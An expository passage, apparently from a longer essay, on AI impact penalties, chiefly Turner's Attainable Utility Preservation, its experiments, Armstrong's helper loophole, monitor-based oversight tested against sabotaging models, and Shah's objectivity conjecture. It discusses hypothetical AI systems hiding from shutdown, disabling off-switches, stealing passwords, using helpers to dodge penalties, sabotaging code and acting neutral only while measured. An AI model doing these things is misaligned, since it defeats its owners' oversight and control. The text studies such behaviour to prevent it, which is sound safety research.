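The designers choose a task reward function *R* and several auxiliary reward functions, *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, which may be random. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the attainable value of the auxiliary function *R*ᵢ. This is the most the system could collect under *R*ᵢ if it took action *a* in state *s* and from then on pursued only *R*ᵢ. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The system then maximises

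*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

The top sum adds up the absolute change in each attainable value. The bottom sum scales the penalty so that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten doesn't change it. The weight *λ* sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose the laboratory system has two auxiliary goals. Goal A rewards a full reagent store, and goal B rewards making a second product on the same equipment. All the numbers here are invented.

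| Action | Task reward | Attainable value of A | Attainable value of B | Summed change | Change divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Start the synthesis | 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Order ten drums first | 0.4 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |

Starting the synthesis uses reagent, which lowers A, and warms the equipment, which raises B. The two changes would cancel out if the formula kept their signs. Without a penalty, the system would order the drums. With a penalty weight of 0.5, and looking only at this step, ordering scores 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 and starting the synthesis scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the system starts the synthesis. Below a weight of 1/3 it would still order the drums, and above 1.5 it would do nothing.

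### Why losses count as well as gains

Turner and colleagues penalise both gains and losses in a system's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, although penalising gains alone might seem enough to limit power, and penalising losses alone enough to prevent damage. They penalise both because of cases where the system expects its owners to switch it off. It can achieve nothing after shutdown, so every auxiliary goal has a low value if the system takes no action. Hiding from the owners would raise all of those values, so a penalty on gains is needed to discourage it. The penalty on losses means that the system has no reason to shut itself down either.

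The two halves of the penalty also cover different acts in the laboratory. Act (e), spoiling the shared stock, passed every rule against gaining power, but AUP penalises it because some auxiliary goals would have used the stock. The penalty may still be small. Suppose there are 30 auxiliary goals with an attainable value of 10 each, and spoiling the stock lowers the value of three of them by 5 each. The change is 15 out of 300, or 0.05. With a weight of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.03, so a system would still skip the pipette rinse if it gained more than that by doing so.

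The penalty also counts only what the system itself could have done with the stock. Turner uses the system's ability to achieve goals as a proxy for people's ability, which works here only if the stock is useful to both.

Whether act (c), storing the supplier's password, incurs a penalty depends on how the attainable values are calculated. As with POWER, the password changes nothing if the calculation assumes a perfect policy. If the system learns the values from experience and has found that logging in brings deliveries, storing the password raises those values and incurs a penalty, even if the supplier issued it to the system.

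A comparison over one step can also miss most of the gain. If the system could copy the password just as easily an hour later, it loses only one hour of access by doing nothing now. Turner and colleagues found this problem with an off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 for every step that the system stays on, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.996. Staying on forever is then worth 250, but disabling the switch now beats waiting one step by only 1, because the system can still disable it at the next step. To fix this, they simulate what follows if the system takes the action and then does nothing for several steps, and compare that with doing nothing throughout, so that the comparison includes the whole 250.

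### Five gridworlds, 2019

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds of a few squares with only dozens of possible states. The agent could move in four directions or stay still. Each world offered a side effect that the task reward did not mention:

- **Crate:** pushing a crate into a corner from which the agent cannot retrieve it.
- **Person:** bumping into somebody who is walking back and forth.
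- **Off-switch:** disabling a switch that would otherwise end the run after two steps.
- **Vase:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then putting it back on the belt.
- **Pallet:** blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

Each trial used a new set of 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The experiments compared AUP with an ordinary learning agent, with versions of AUP that each had one feature changed, and with relative reachability, an earlier penalty by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues on losing the ability to reach other states. Apart from the ordinary agent and one version of AUP, all the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world.

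| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
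| AUP that counts only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

To pass the off-switch test, an agent had to leave the switch alone and therefore not finish the task. The model-free version failed the test because it could compare only one step at a time.

In the crate world, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable values for different goals tend to change together. Otherwise, one would expect to need an enormous number of random functions before finding one whose attainable value was affected by a cornered crate. But Turner and colleagues also expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it compared each action with doing nothing at that step, as AUP does, and counted gains as well as losses. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for those two choices than for using random goals.

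### SafeLife, 2020

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved the experiments to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife is a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The levels have billions of possible states, and an agent can upset a pattern just by walking near it. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. Its reward did not depend on the green patterns, and the side-effect score measured how far these ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

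The agent could not have learned from a separate random reward for each of billions of states, so Turner and colleagues let it act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each screen into one number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain, then learned the task with the penalty applied. This version of the formula omitted the scale and gradually raised the weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

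The main comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in still surroundings | 28% | Higher |
| The same with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

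AUP did worst on the second task, where it earned less reward than either of two agents without penalties and took about 780 steps per run, compared with PPO's 472. On the last task it removed only a quarter of the side effects.

Turner and colleagues also tried a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. With this penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP on the second and fourth tasks, but earned less reward. In still surroundings, counting changed cells comes close to directly measuring damage to the green patterns. Where yellow cells kept appearing, the penalty usually left the agent wandering about without earning any reward.

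Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. If the penalty works by averaging over goals, a larger sample should be better. Turner and colleagues think a better understanding of the learned values would help explain the result. They also noticed that the AUP agent learned faster than PPO once the penalty was switched on, and suspect that the penalty guided learning in some way unrelated to side effects. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from preserving abilities.

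The results varied with the randomly generated levels, and side effects tended to rise as the agent trained on more of them. Even so, AUP's worst setting beat PPO's at each number of levels.

Both studies support the claim that a penalty built from random goals can prevent some damage nobody listed. They provide much less evidence about power, because apart from the off-switch, no test offered the agent anything like money, passwords or helpers to acquire. People had also already chosen the state variables. A gridworld state records where the crate is and ignores the colour of the floor, so every random reward function concerns things that matter to the test. A laboratory's designers would have to choose the variables themselves, and including which lamp is lit would change the penalty.

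### Doing nothing as a baseline

Two of the three baselines in the gridworld table cause problems. Comparing the world with its starting state penalises changes that would have happened anyway, so the agent blocked the pallet. Comparing it with a world in which the agent never acted gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. The vase would have fallen off the belt without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation, and the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. AUP's stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoids both problems.

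In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out that an agent should sometimes undo its own actions. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. They conclude that a new baseline is needed that lets an agent reverse the steps it took towards a task but not the results of the task. For tasks with a definite end point, they suggest using a diagram of causes and effects to separate the two.

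Doing nothing can also be unsafe. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, and the laboratory system could boil a flask dry if it left the heater on. A penalty based on simulating the system heating the flask and then doing nothing would penalise it for an accident it was planning to prevent. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the system's actual plan instead. Experts could also design a safe default policy, but Lindner and colleagues think this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible.

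In environments that react strongly to small disturbances, almost any action leads to a very different future. A heavy penalty stops the system from acting, while a light one allows real damage as well as harmless changes. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, much as Armstrong and Levinstein did.

The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI would choose the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste was toxic and another reaction gave off only oxygen. AUP measures abilities instead of mass, but a toxic by-product and a harmless one could change the AI's ability to achieve random goals by the same amount. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that reflect the harm, but the penalty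 would then depend on human values.

### Scale, weight and the cost of the calculation

In the 2019 gridworlds, finishing the task ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. The formula counted this as a total loss of ability. The penalty divided by the scale was exactly 1, which made reaching the goal worth 1 − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty's weight. When *λ* was above 1, the agent never finished the task.

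In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious as the final penalty weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights it stopped moving altogether. Armstrong and Levinstein warned about lowering a high weight until the system acts, and Lindner and colleagues add that fixed-size reductions may skip the range of useful weights. In the worked example, that range ran from 1/3 to 1.5, so trying 2, then 1.7, then 0.3 would miss it.

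Attainable values also require a lot of computation, because for each one the system must learn to pursue a goal that nobody wants it to pursue. The increase in SafeLife was moderate, with each AUP trial taking 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for PPO. Relative reachability would have needed a comparison between every pair of states. But the AUP penalty is only as accurate as the learned values, so an agent that poorly estimates what a password opens would also poorly estimate the penalty for storing it.

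### Power held by a helper

Stuart Armstrong's objection to AUP concerns act (d), in which the laboratory system starts a helper program on another machine. The penalty measures what the system itself could attain. If a helper holds the power and uses it for the system's task, the power available for that task can grow while the system's own attainable values stay much the same. The stepwise baseline makes this worse, because the helper keeps running whether or not the system acts, so its later work is part of the baseline and adds no penalty.

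Armstrong concluded that, under the stepwise baseline, a helper can neutralise all the kinds of penalty he examined. Under the baseline of never having acted, a helper still mostly neutralises AUP, but not relative reachability. Relative reachability is meant to keep a system able to reach many states, and a helper doesn't undo that. AUP is meant to stop a system from becoming more powerful, so it matters more whether the system or its helper has the extra power.

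Turner replied by proposing to use the task's own reward function as the only auxiliary one. A helper that advances the task would then raise the quantity the penalty measures. The system also couldn't hide the gain in its penalised reward. That reward is the task reward minus the penalty, so the most the system could attain under it never exceeds the most it could attain under the task reward.

This is a good answer if the system's predictions include everything the helper will contribute. The penalty still applies only once, when the system starts the helper, and a helper that works for months may gain the system more than the penalty takes away. Using the task reward also gives up much of the original idea, since random goals were supposed to protect things the task reward leaves out.

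### Scores in place of attainable values

A language-model agent has no table of states that could be used to calculate attainable values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces those values with scores from "overseers", which can be anything that gives an action a number, such as a smaller language model. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's score for an action and its score for a safe default action.

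They drop the scale and let the weight adjust itself. After each step,

new *λ* = *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*),

where *ℓ* is the harm that occurred, between 0 and 1, *α* is the rate of harm that the designers will accept, and *η* is the size of the adjustment. If *η* and *α* are both 0.1, a fully harmful step raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01.

Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* steps the average harm is at most

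*α* + [(*λ*\* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1]/*n*.

Here *λ*₀ is the starting weight and *λ*\* is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the default. If *λ*\* is 1, *λ*₀ is 0 and *η* is 0.1, the second term adds 11 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.1 points after 1,000 steps. The result holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an opponent picks. It requires that the default never causes harm, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the default, and that somebody observes the harm after each step. If reports of harm are delayed or noisy, a weaker bound still holds.

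They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled unethical actions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table gives averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
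| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates came close to the targets, and the loosest target did not reduce reward. Oversight reduced performance more in a coding test, where weaker models reviewed the work of a stronger one that sometimes had instructions to sabotage it. With a target of 10 per cent, sabotaged work got through in 9.7 per cent of 300 cases, but the share of problems solved fell from 29 per cent without oversight to 15.3 per cent.

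Overman and Bayati do not claim to limit power. In their game, the overseers judged ethics, so the penalty depends on human values, and a system without models of people could not calculate it. The method does not require such overseers, though. The laboratory's designers could instead use a meter reading, a count of outgoing connections and the cost of an order, and leave people to report the harm.

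The guarantee covers a long-run average, as the average caps on spending do. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this suits frequent, small violations better than extremely rare catastrophes. For example, a system that needs to steal only one password could do so and still meet almost any target.

### Whether a penalty on change limits power

AUP penalises a system for becoming either weaker or stronger, so it tends to preserve whatever power the system starts with. If the owners gave the laboratory system access to every account on the first day, AUP would discourage it from giving up any of that access. The owners could still withdraw the access, since the penalty covers only changes caused by the system's own actions. A penalty on gains alone would be closer to a limit on power, but none of the agents in the gridworld tests had one. Such a penalty would also allow act (e).

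The 2019 formula also sets no ceiling on power. If the attainable values add up to 10 and the system doubles them in one step, the change divided by the scale is 1. If it doubles them in ten equal steps, the total is only 0.72 because the scale grows along the way. Once the values add up to 1,000, the same gain of 10 adds only about 0.01, so the penalty for further gains shrinks as the system acquires more power. The SafeLife version has no scale, so its penalty does not shrink this way, but a large enough task reward can still outweigh it.

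Turner (2022) says in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that his approach reduces agents' impact but does not reliably prevent them from seeking power.

Turner's first version of AUP came closer to a cap. The task score could never exceed 1, and penalties added up over a fixed period. He measured penalties in units of a small reference act, making one paperclip, and gave the system a budget of *N* units. An action that used more than *N* units would score below zero, so doing nothing would always be better. He proposed starting with a very small *N* and raising it until the system became useful. The designers would have to decide when to stop, and Turner saw no reliable way to find the lowest workable and safe budget automatically without using human values.

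## Whether a rule can be neutral, safe and useful at once

AUP may not be the only method that needs some information about human values. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, conjectures that no measure of a system's impact can be objective, safe and useful at once. He calls a measure objective if it doesn't depend on human values, safe if it rules out every catastrophic plan, and useful if it still lets the system do things that people want. The conjecture is relevant to limits on acquiring resources and power, which must also allow some plans and forbid others.

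*Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Turner started, quotes the conjecture from a March 2019 newsletter. Shah thought that researchers working on impact measures clearly aimed for objectivity and safety but usually wrote little about usefulness. He believes the conjecture, but has said that he hasn't proved it and that his argument isn't strong enough to convince everyone. He would like anyone who proposes a measure to explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. Turner replied that people easily mistake "I don't see how to do it" for "nobody can do it", and that such beliefs had already held back research on impact measures.

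### A penalty that permits only inaction

Turner listed 16 criteria for a good impact measure. For example, it should work with any goal and in any environment, penalise larger and less reversible changes more, and be practical to calculate. He also wanted it not to depend on human values, because designers want it as a backup in case a system learns those values wrongly, and a backup that relied on the same learning would fail at the same time.

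Shah described a useless penalty that meets nearly all of these criteria. The penalty is 0 for doing nothing and 2 for everything else. If the task score can't exceed 1 and doing nothing scores 0, any action scores −1 at best after the penalty, so the system does nothing. Shah thought the penalty clearly failed only one criterion, that a measure should capture a natural and clearly defined concept, and he pointed out that people disagree about what is natural. The penalty arguably also fails to scale with the size of a change, but he accepted this because the system never makes a large change. He wanted to add a criterion that the AI be able to do things.

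If this penalty were altered slightly so that doing nothing also incurred a penalty of 2, every plan would lose the same amount and the system would behave as if it had no penalty. The Arbital entry *Low impact* explains how this could happen by accident. Suppose a system's penalty counts the variables its actions affect. While its model of the world is crude, most actions seem to affect only a few. Later it learns that every action, even switching its own transistors, slightly influences everything within its reach. All plans then get the same maximum penalty, so a system that seemed careful in training could lose its restraint afterwards.

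### The argument in steps

Shah's example concerns AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players of the board game Go. People could have cared enormously about being better than machines at games, and AlphaGo would then have been a catastrophe. He asks how a measure could allow AlphaGo in our world without knowing something about our values. One can set out the reasoning as follows:

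1. Whether an outcome is a catastrophe depends on what people value.
2. A value-neutral rule allows or forbids a plan because of the physical facts alone. If the facts stay the same and the values change, the rule still allows the same plans.
3. A useful rule allows at least one plan that changes something.
4. For any such plan, there are possible values under which its result would be a catastrophe.
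5. So a useful value-neutral rule always allows a plan that would be a catastrophe under some possible values.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make step 1 precise. They represent the designer's preferences with a reward function and compare an agent's results with two reference values. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what the designer can expect from a very simple process unrelated to those preferences, such as one that picks every state at random. Results are more catastrophic the closer they are to the orthogonal value. For example, if the baseline were 100 and the orthogonal value 0, a robot that knocked over a vase might leave 99.9, which is harmful but not catastrophic. An agent that left 5 would have undone most of what people had built up. All of these values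 change with the designer's preferences, even if the physical events are the same.

Step 4 is true only because it allows very strange values. Turner gives the example of an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. Under values this strange, even doing nothing can be unsafe, since somebody could regard an idle machine as the worst possible outcome. Shah's penalty would then be unsafe too. No value-neutral rule, useful or not, is safe under all conceivable values.

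A rule only has to suit the people who actually exist. Turner argues that a system could beat us at Go and still leave us able to switch it off, and that one defeat wouldn't ruin everything people want. People who still have energy, time and resources can usually recover from a bad event or make things better somewhere else. Another researcher replied that some people might want an AI never to cause extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation, and that a single failure would ruin this goal, just as one loss would ruin the goal of never losing at Go. This objection is stronger than the Go example because many people might actually hold that value. Turner accepted that AUP does nothing about suffering inside a system's own computations, which he considers a separate problem. A compute budget could limit the number of such simulations but probably couldn't prevent them entirely.

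Turner also asked critics to describe a terrible outcome that involves little impact. One reply was that the most likely disaster is gradual. People rely on AI systems to cope with a world that changes faster and faster, and they slowly lose the ability to steer it. No single step has to have a larger impact than the help people wanted. Turner answered that a limit on each system would at least slow this down.

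### How values show up in physical facts

Step 2 assumes that we can change people's values without changing the physical facts, but people act on their values. If they thought that a Go program would be a catastrophe, they would protest, pass laws and switch the program off. A value-neutral rule can respond to all of those events.

Turner's main reply to Shah is that AUP accounts for the chance that people will switch the system off when it calculates what the system could achieve after each action. Suppose the attainable values add up to 10 if the system stays on, and an action would raise the chance of shutdown from zero to 30 per cent. The total falls by 30 per cent to 7, so the penalty is 0.3 before weighting. The system therefore avoids actions that its owners would disapprove of enough to switch it off, although nobody has told it what they value. Turner describes this as awareness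 of values through approval.

Shah welcomed this but thought that it depended heavily on the environment and captured only part of what people want. For example, the system would not stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth, even if it knew that people wanted it to. He added that the more AUP relies on approval, the less it meets Turner's own criterion of not depending on values. Turner answered that the method doesn't need anyone to supply it with learned values.

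Approval would protect the laboratory's owners only from acts they notice. If the system stores the supplier's password and nobody finds out, the chance of shutdown doesn't rise. A system without models of people would also be poor at predicting disapproval. It might learn from experience that a shutdown usually follows a large reagent order, but it couldn't work out that the owners would react the same way to something they had never seen.

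Marklund and colleagues give three reasons why the course of events without an agent usually also carries information about human preferences: people have already improved their surroundings, they will go on doing so, and evolution has fitted their preferences to the Earth. People like oxygen, for instance, and the air contains it, although nobody put it there for them. A rule that tells a system to stay close to what would have happened without it therefore favours people without mentioning them. Shah and colleagues built a method that infers preferences from the state of the world, much as somebody who finds a room full of unbroken vases can guess that the owner cares about vases. The method has to assume that somebody has been acting on the room to get what they want.

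### Neutral content and neutral justification

Calling a rule "objective" can mean that its content is neutral or that its justification is. The content is neutral if the rule doesn't refer to human values, and the justification is neutral if the reasons for choosing the rule don't refer to what humans want. A cap of 20 kilowatt-hours has neutral content, but its designers chose it because they care about the electricity bill and the compound.

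Shah's argument is strong against choosing a rule without considering human values, since only luck would then produce one that forbade the plans people dread and allowed the ones they want. The argument is much weaker against a rule that doesn't refer to human values, because designers can compare many such rules and keep one that suits people. The system then follows the rule without knowing why they kept it. Such a rule also gives Turner most of what he wanted from a backup, since it doesn't fail when the system learns values wrongly, though it can still fail if the designers made a mistake.

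But the designers can choose a rule only by considering plans they can think of. Shah assumes that a misaligned superintelligent system would search for any catastrophic plan the rule had missed, so a rule that works in every case the designers imagined may still not be safe. Several of the laboratory rules had gaps like this. For example, a cap on fresh catalyst stopped working when the system learned to recover catalyst from the waste drum.

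### How little human input would be enough

Victoria Krakovna, whose relative reachability penalty was an alternative to AUP in the gridworld tests, thinks that a neutral measure would mostly respond to things people don't care about, such as heat and the positions of air molecules. If AUP used random goals, for example, most of them would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. A system that couldn't perceive individual molecules would avoid this problem, but one whose perception was no better than ours could miss a poisonous gas.

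In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she largely agreed with Shah and said that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values. She doesn't consider this very important, because a measure is worth having if it needs less information about people than learning all their values would. Designers could put that information into the description of the world, for example by deciding whether it matters which lamp is lit, or into the weights on different options. She also thinks that a separate term for low impact could make a system's reward function easier for people to understand.

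Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool while crossing a room. This hardly matters if the water is ordinary, but it may matter a lot if somebody needed that particular water. Armstrong, like Naiff and Goel, concludes that defining low impact requires information about some human preferences, but not all of them.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, is less optimistic. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, he suspects that designers would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Producing it might take as much human input as learning people's values, in which case designers could use those values directly. He calls this an impression rather than a belief.

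One way to compare these amounts of input is to count bits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a very capable agent that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes, and measures how many bits of information the goal carries about what the designer really wants. Under its conditions, a safe goal would need an impractically large number of bits. By comparison, a cap chosen from 1,024 possible settings carries at most 10 bits about the designers' preferences.

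Ten bits could not make such a goal safe, but limiting the agent's abilities may require much less information. In the model, random or simple behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe takes competence. An agent that made random changes to an electricity grid's software, for example, would struggle to get any accepted. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy find that constraining a capable agent by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that a simple limit can be both safe and useful, but somebody still has to find the right amount, and limits on resources restrict ability only indirectly.

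### Why a broad category can be simpler

Yudkowsky's argument for limiting impact in general, rather than only bad impact, also concerns how much information it takes to specify the limit. Even if an AI already had a good scientific description of the world, it would take a very long message in those terms to specify exactly which effects people consider bad. A category that includes every effect covers the bad ones and many harmless ones, and may take only a short message to specify. He compares this with a library that holds every possible book. One sentence describes its contents completely, whereas describing a library with a single book means giving the text of that book. The AI would minimise its effects in general and check the remaining ones with a human operator.

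The difficulty is that some effects are the purpose of the task. *Low impact* discusses an AI that has to paint all cars pink. People noticing the new colour is an effect, but the designers don't want the AI to prevent it. If they exempt every consequence of the finished job, they also exempt the effects of paint made of tiny self-copying machines. People are happy with the first consequence and not the second, so judging between them brings human values back in. The entry suggests that designers might list the few further effects they want to allow, or have the AI report its largest expected effects to its operators.

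A broad rule with exemptions probably works better for limiting what an AI system acquires than for limiting its impact. "Undue" gains in power are hard to specify, but a rule can cover every chemical drum, credential and running program the system obtains, then exempt what the job needs. The exemptions might fit on one page for a system making 10 grams of a compound, but they would be much longer for one running a whole company.

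### Checking whether a method favours some goals

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger doubts that adding an impact penalty to a training objective will help with a model that has learned the wrong goal, because that model may not pursue the training objective at all. He proposes instead to divide a model into its goal and the procedure it uses to pursue goals, and to use the mathematics of impact to check that the procedure doesn't help some goals more than others.

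Hubinger worries that AI could be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to specify, and that these goals would then win out over everything else people care about. To measure this imbalance, he applies the same procedure to many goals and calculates how much each one gains compared with doing nothing. AUP's penalty depends on the average size of such changes, while his measure is their standard deviation, which shows how unequal they are. If three goals gain 5 each, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 0. If they gain 0, 5 and 10, the average is still 5, but the standard deviation is about 4.1.

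A rule with neutral content can still fail to be neutral in its effects on different goals. A cap on electricity, for example, would hinder a laboratory that runs furnaces far more than one that writes reports.

Commenters objected that some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, can't gain from any procedure, so even a fair procedure would have a high standard deviation. Shah doubted that designers could cleanly separate a model's goal from its procedure. Another objection was that a deceptive model might behave neutrally only while being measured.

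### Whether limits on power do better than limits on harm

People disagree about which harms matter, but almost all their aims require some of the same means. The philosopher John Rawls used this idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to compare people's shares of society's benefits without judging their aims. He counted "primary goods", the things a rational person would want whatever else they wanted. His list included rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth.

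If an AI took control of the food supply, the courts and the electricity grid, a monk, a banker and a Go champion would all lose the means to live as they chose. Designers could forbid such a takeover without knowing whose aims were right. Changing people's values within the normal human range would make little difference, so Shah's argument is much weaker against this rule than against a limit on harm.

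Turner calls an event an objective catastrophe if, like an asteroid strike, it destroys many agents' ability to get what they want. He conjectures that AIs with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because they gain power to pursue those goals. A comment in *Human values are complicated and fragile* proposes the narrower claim that if the best policy for a non-malicious goal is catastrophic, the reason is power-seeking. Even this narrower claim, if true, would give designers a good reason to limit power, because the limit would remove the main cause of catastrophe without anyone having to describe the harm.

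There are several reasons to doubt this argument. Rawls's list is neutral between human ways of life, but writing it takes information about humans. Rights and income depend on institutions, and a system without models of people couldn't work out the list for itself. Rawls later based the list on an ideal of citizens as free and equal persons, rather than simply on what people happen to want. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods are not equally useful for all aims. For example, a community that wants its mountain left alone may lose what it values most if a mine opens there, even if the mine raises everybody's income. Amartya Sen argued in 1979 that the same goods enable some people to do more than others, since a disabled person may need more income to get around as easily as someone else.

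Another comment in *Human values are complicated and fragile* accepts that most objective catastrophes are also catastrophes for humans, but asks how well this would hold under optimisation. A powerful system that had to avoid only objective catastrophes might find an outcome that ruined people but left most kinds of agent unharmed. Turner imagines an event that traumatises humans so badly that they can no longer get what they want, while trout and AIs are unaffected. He argues that people would then have lost the ability to do almost anything, so their power would have fallen. This is right, but a measure averaged over many kinds of agent would hardly change. Designers would have to specify that human power counts, which brings back the problem of identifying humans.

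A system can also cause a disaster without acquiring anything beyond its limits. If the 10 grams of compound are a nerve agent, the system can stay within its limits on electricity, reagent and passwords and still make something that kills people. A limit on power is therefore not safe in Shah's sense, which covers every catastrophe. It is more plausible as protection against an AI taking control, and designers would need other safeguards against other catastrophes.

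Limits on power also have the greatest advantage over limits on harm when the gains in power are very large. Almost everyone, whatever their values, would object to an AI that controlled the whole chemical industry. Whether anyone should object to an AI acquiring ten extra drums of a reagent depends on who else needs it and what for, and limits on power were supposed to avoid such questions.

### How much is enough for 10 grams

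Even if designers agree to limit reagent and count only the grams in the laboratory, they still have to set the cap. Suppose each attempt at the synthesis uses 20 grams and has an 80% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts.

| Reagent allowance | Possible attempts | Chance of getting the compound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 grams | 1 | 80% |
| 40 grams | 2 | 96% |
| 60 grams | 3 | 99.2% |
| 80 grams | 4 | 99.84% |

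Chemistry determines these chances but not which allowance is right. Each extra 20 grams makes failure less likely but gives a faulty system 20 more grams to waste or divert. If the compound is for a classroom demonstration, 20 grams may be enough. If a patient needs it tomorrow, the owners might allow 80 grams and pay for a courier as well.

A rule to use "no more than necessary" doesn't help, because no allowance makes success certain. The system could calculate the smallest allowance that gives a 95 per cent chance of success, which is 40 grams, but somebody has to choose the 95 per cent. Bostrom's paperclip agent has the same problem, since its goal doesn't specify how certain of success it must be.

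Designers could instead take the cap from records, for example by allowing the most reagent that any chemist used in any of the last 50 successful batches. The system could apply this rule without knowing anything about chemists, but the cap would still reflect their judgements about when to try again and when to give up. It could also be wrong in unusual circumstances. If the reagent became scarce and a hospital needed it, the records would still give the old cap, and somebody who knew about the hospital would have to lower it.
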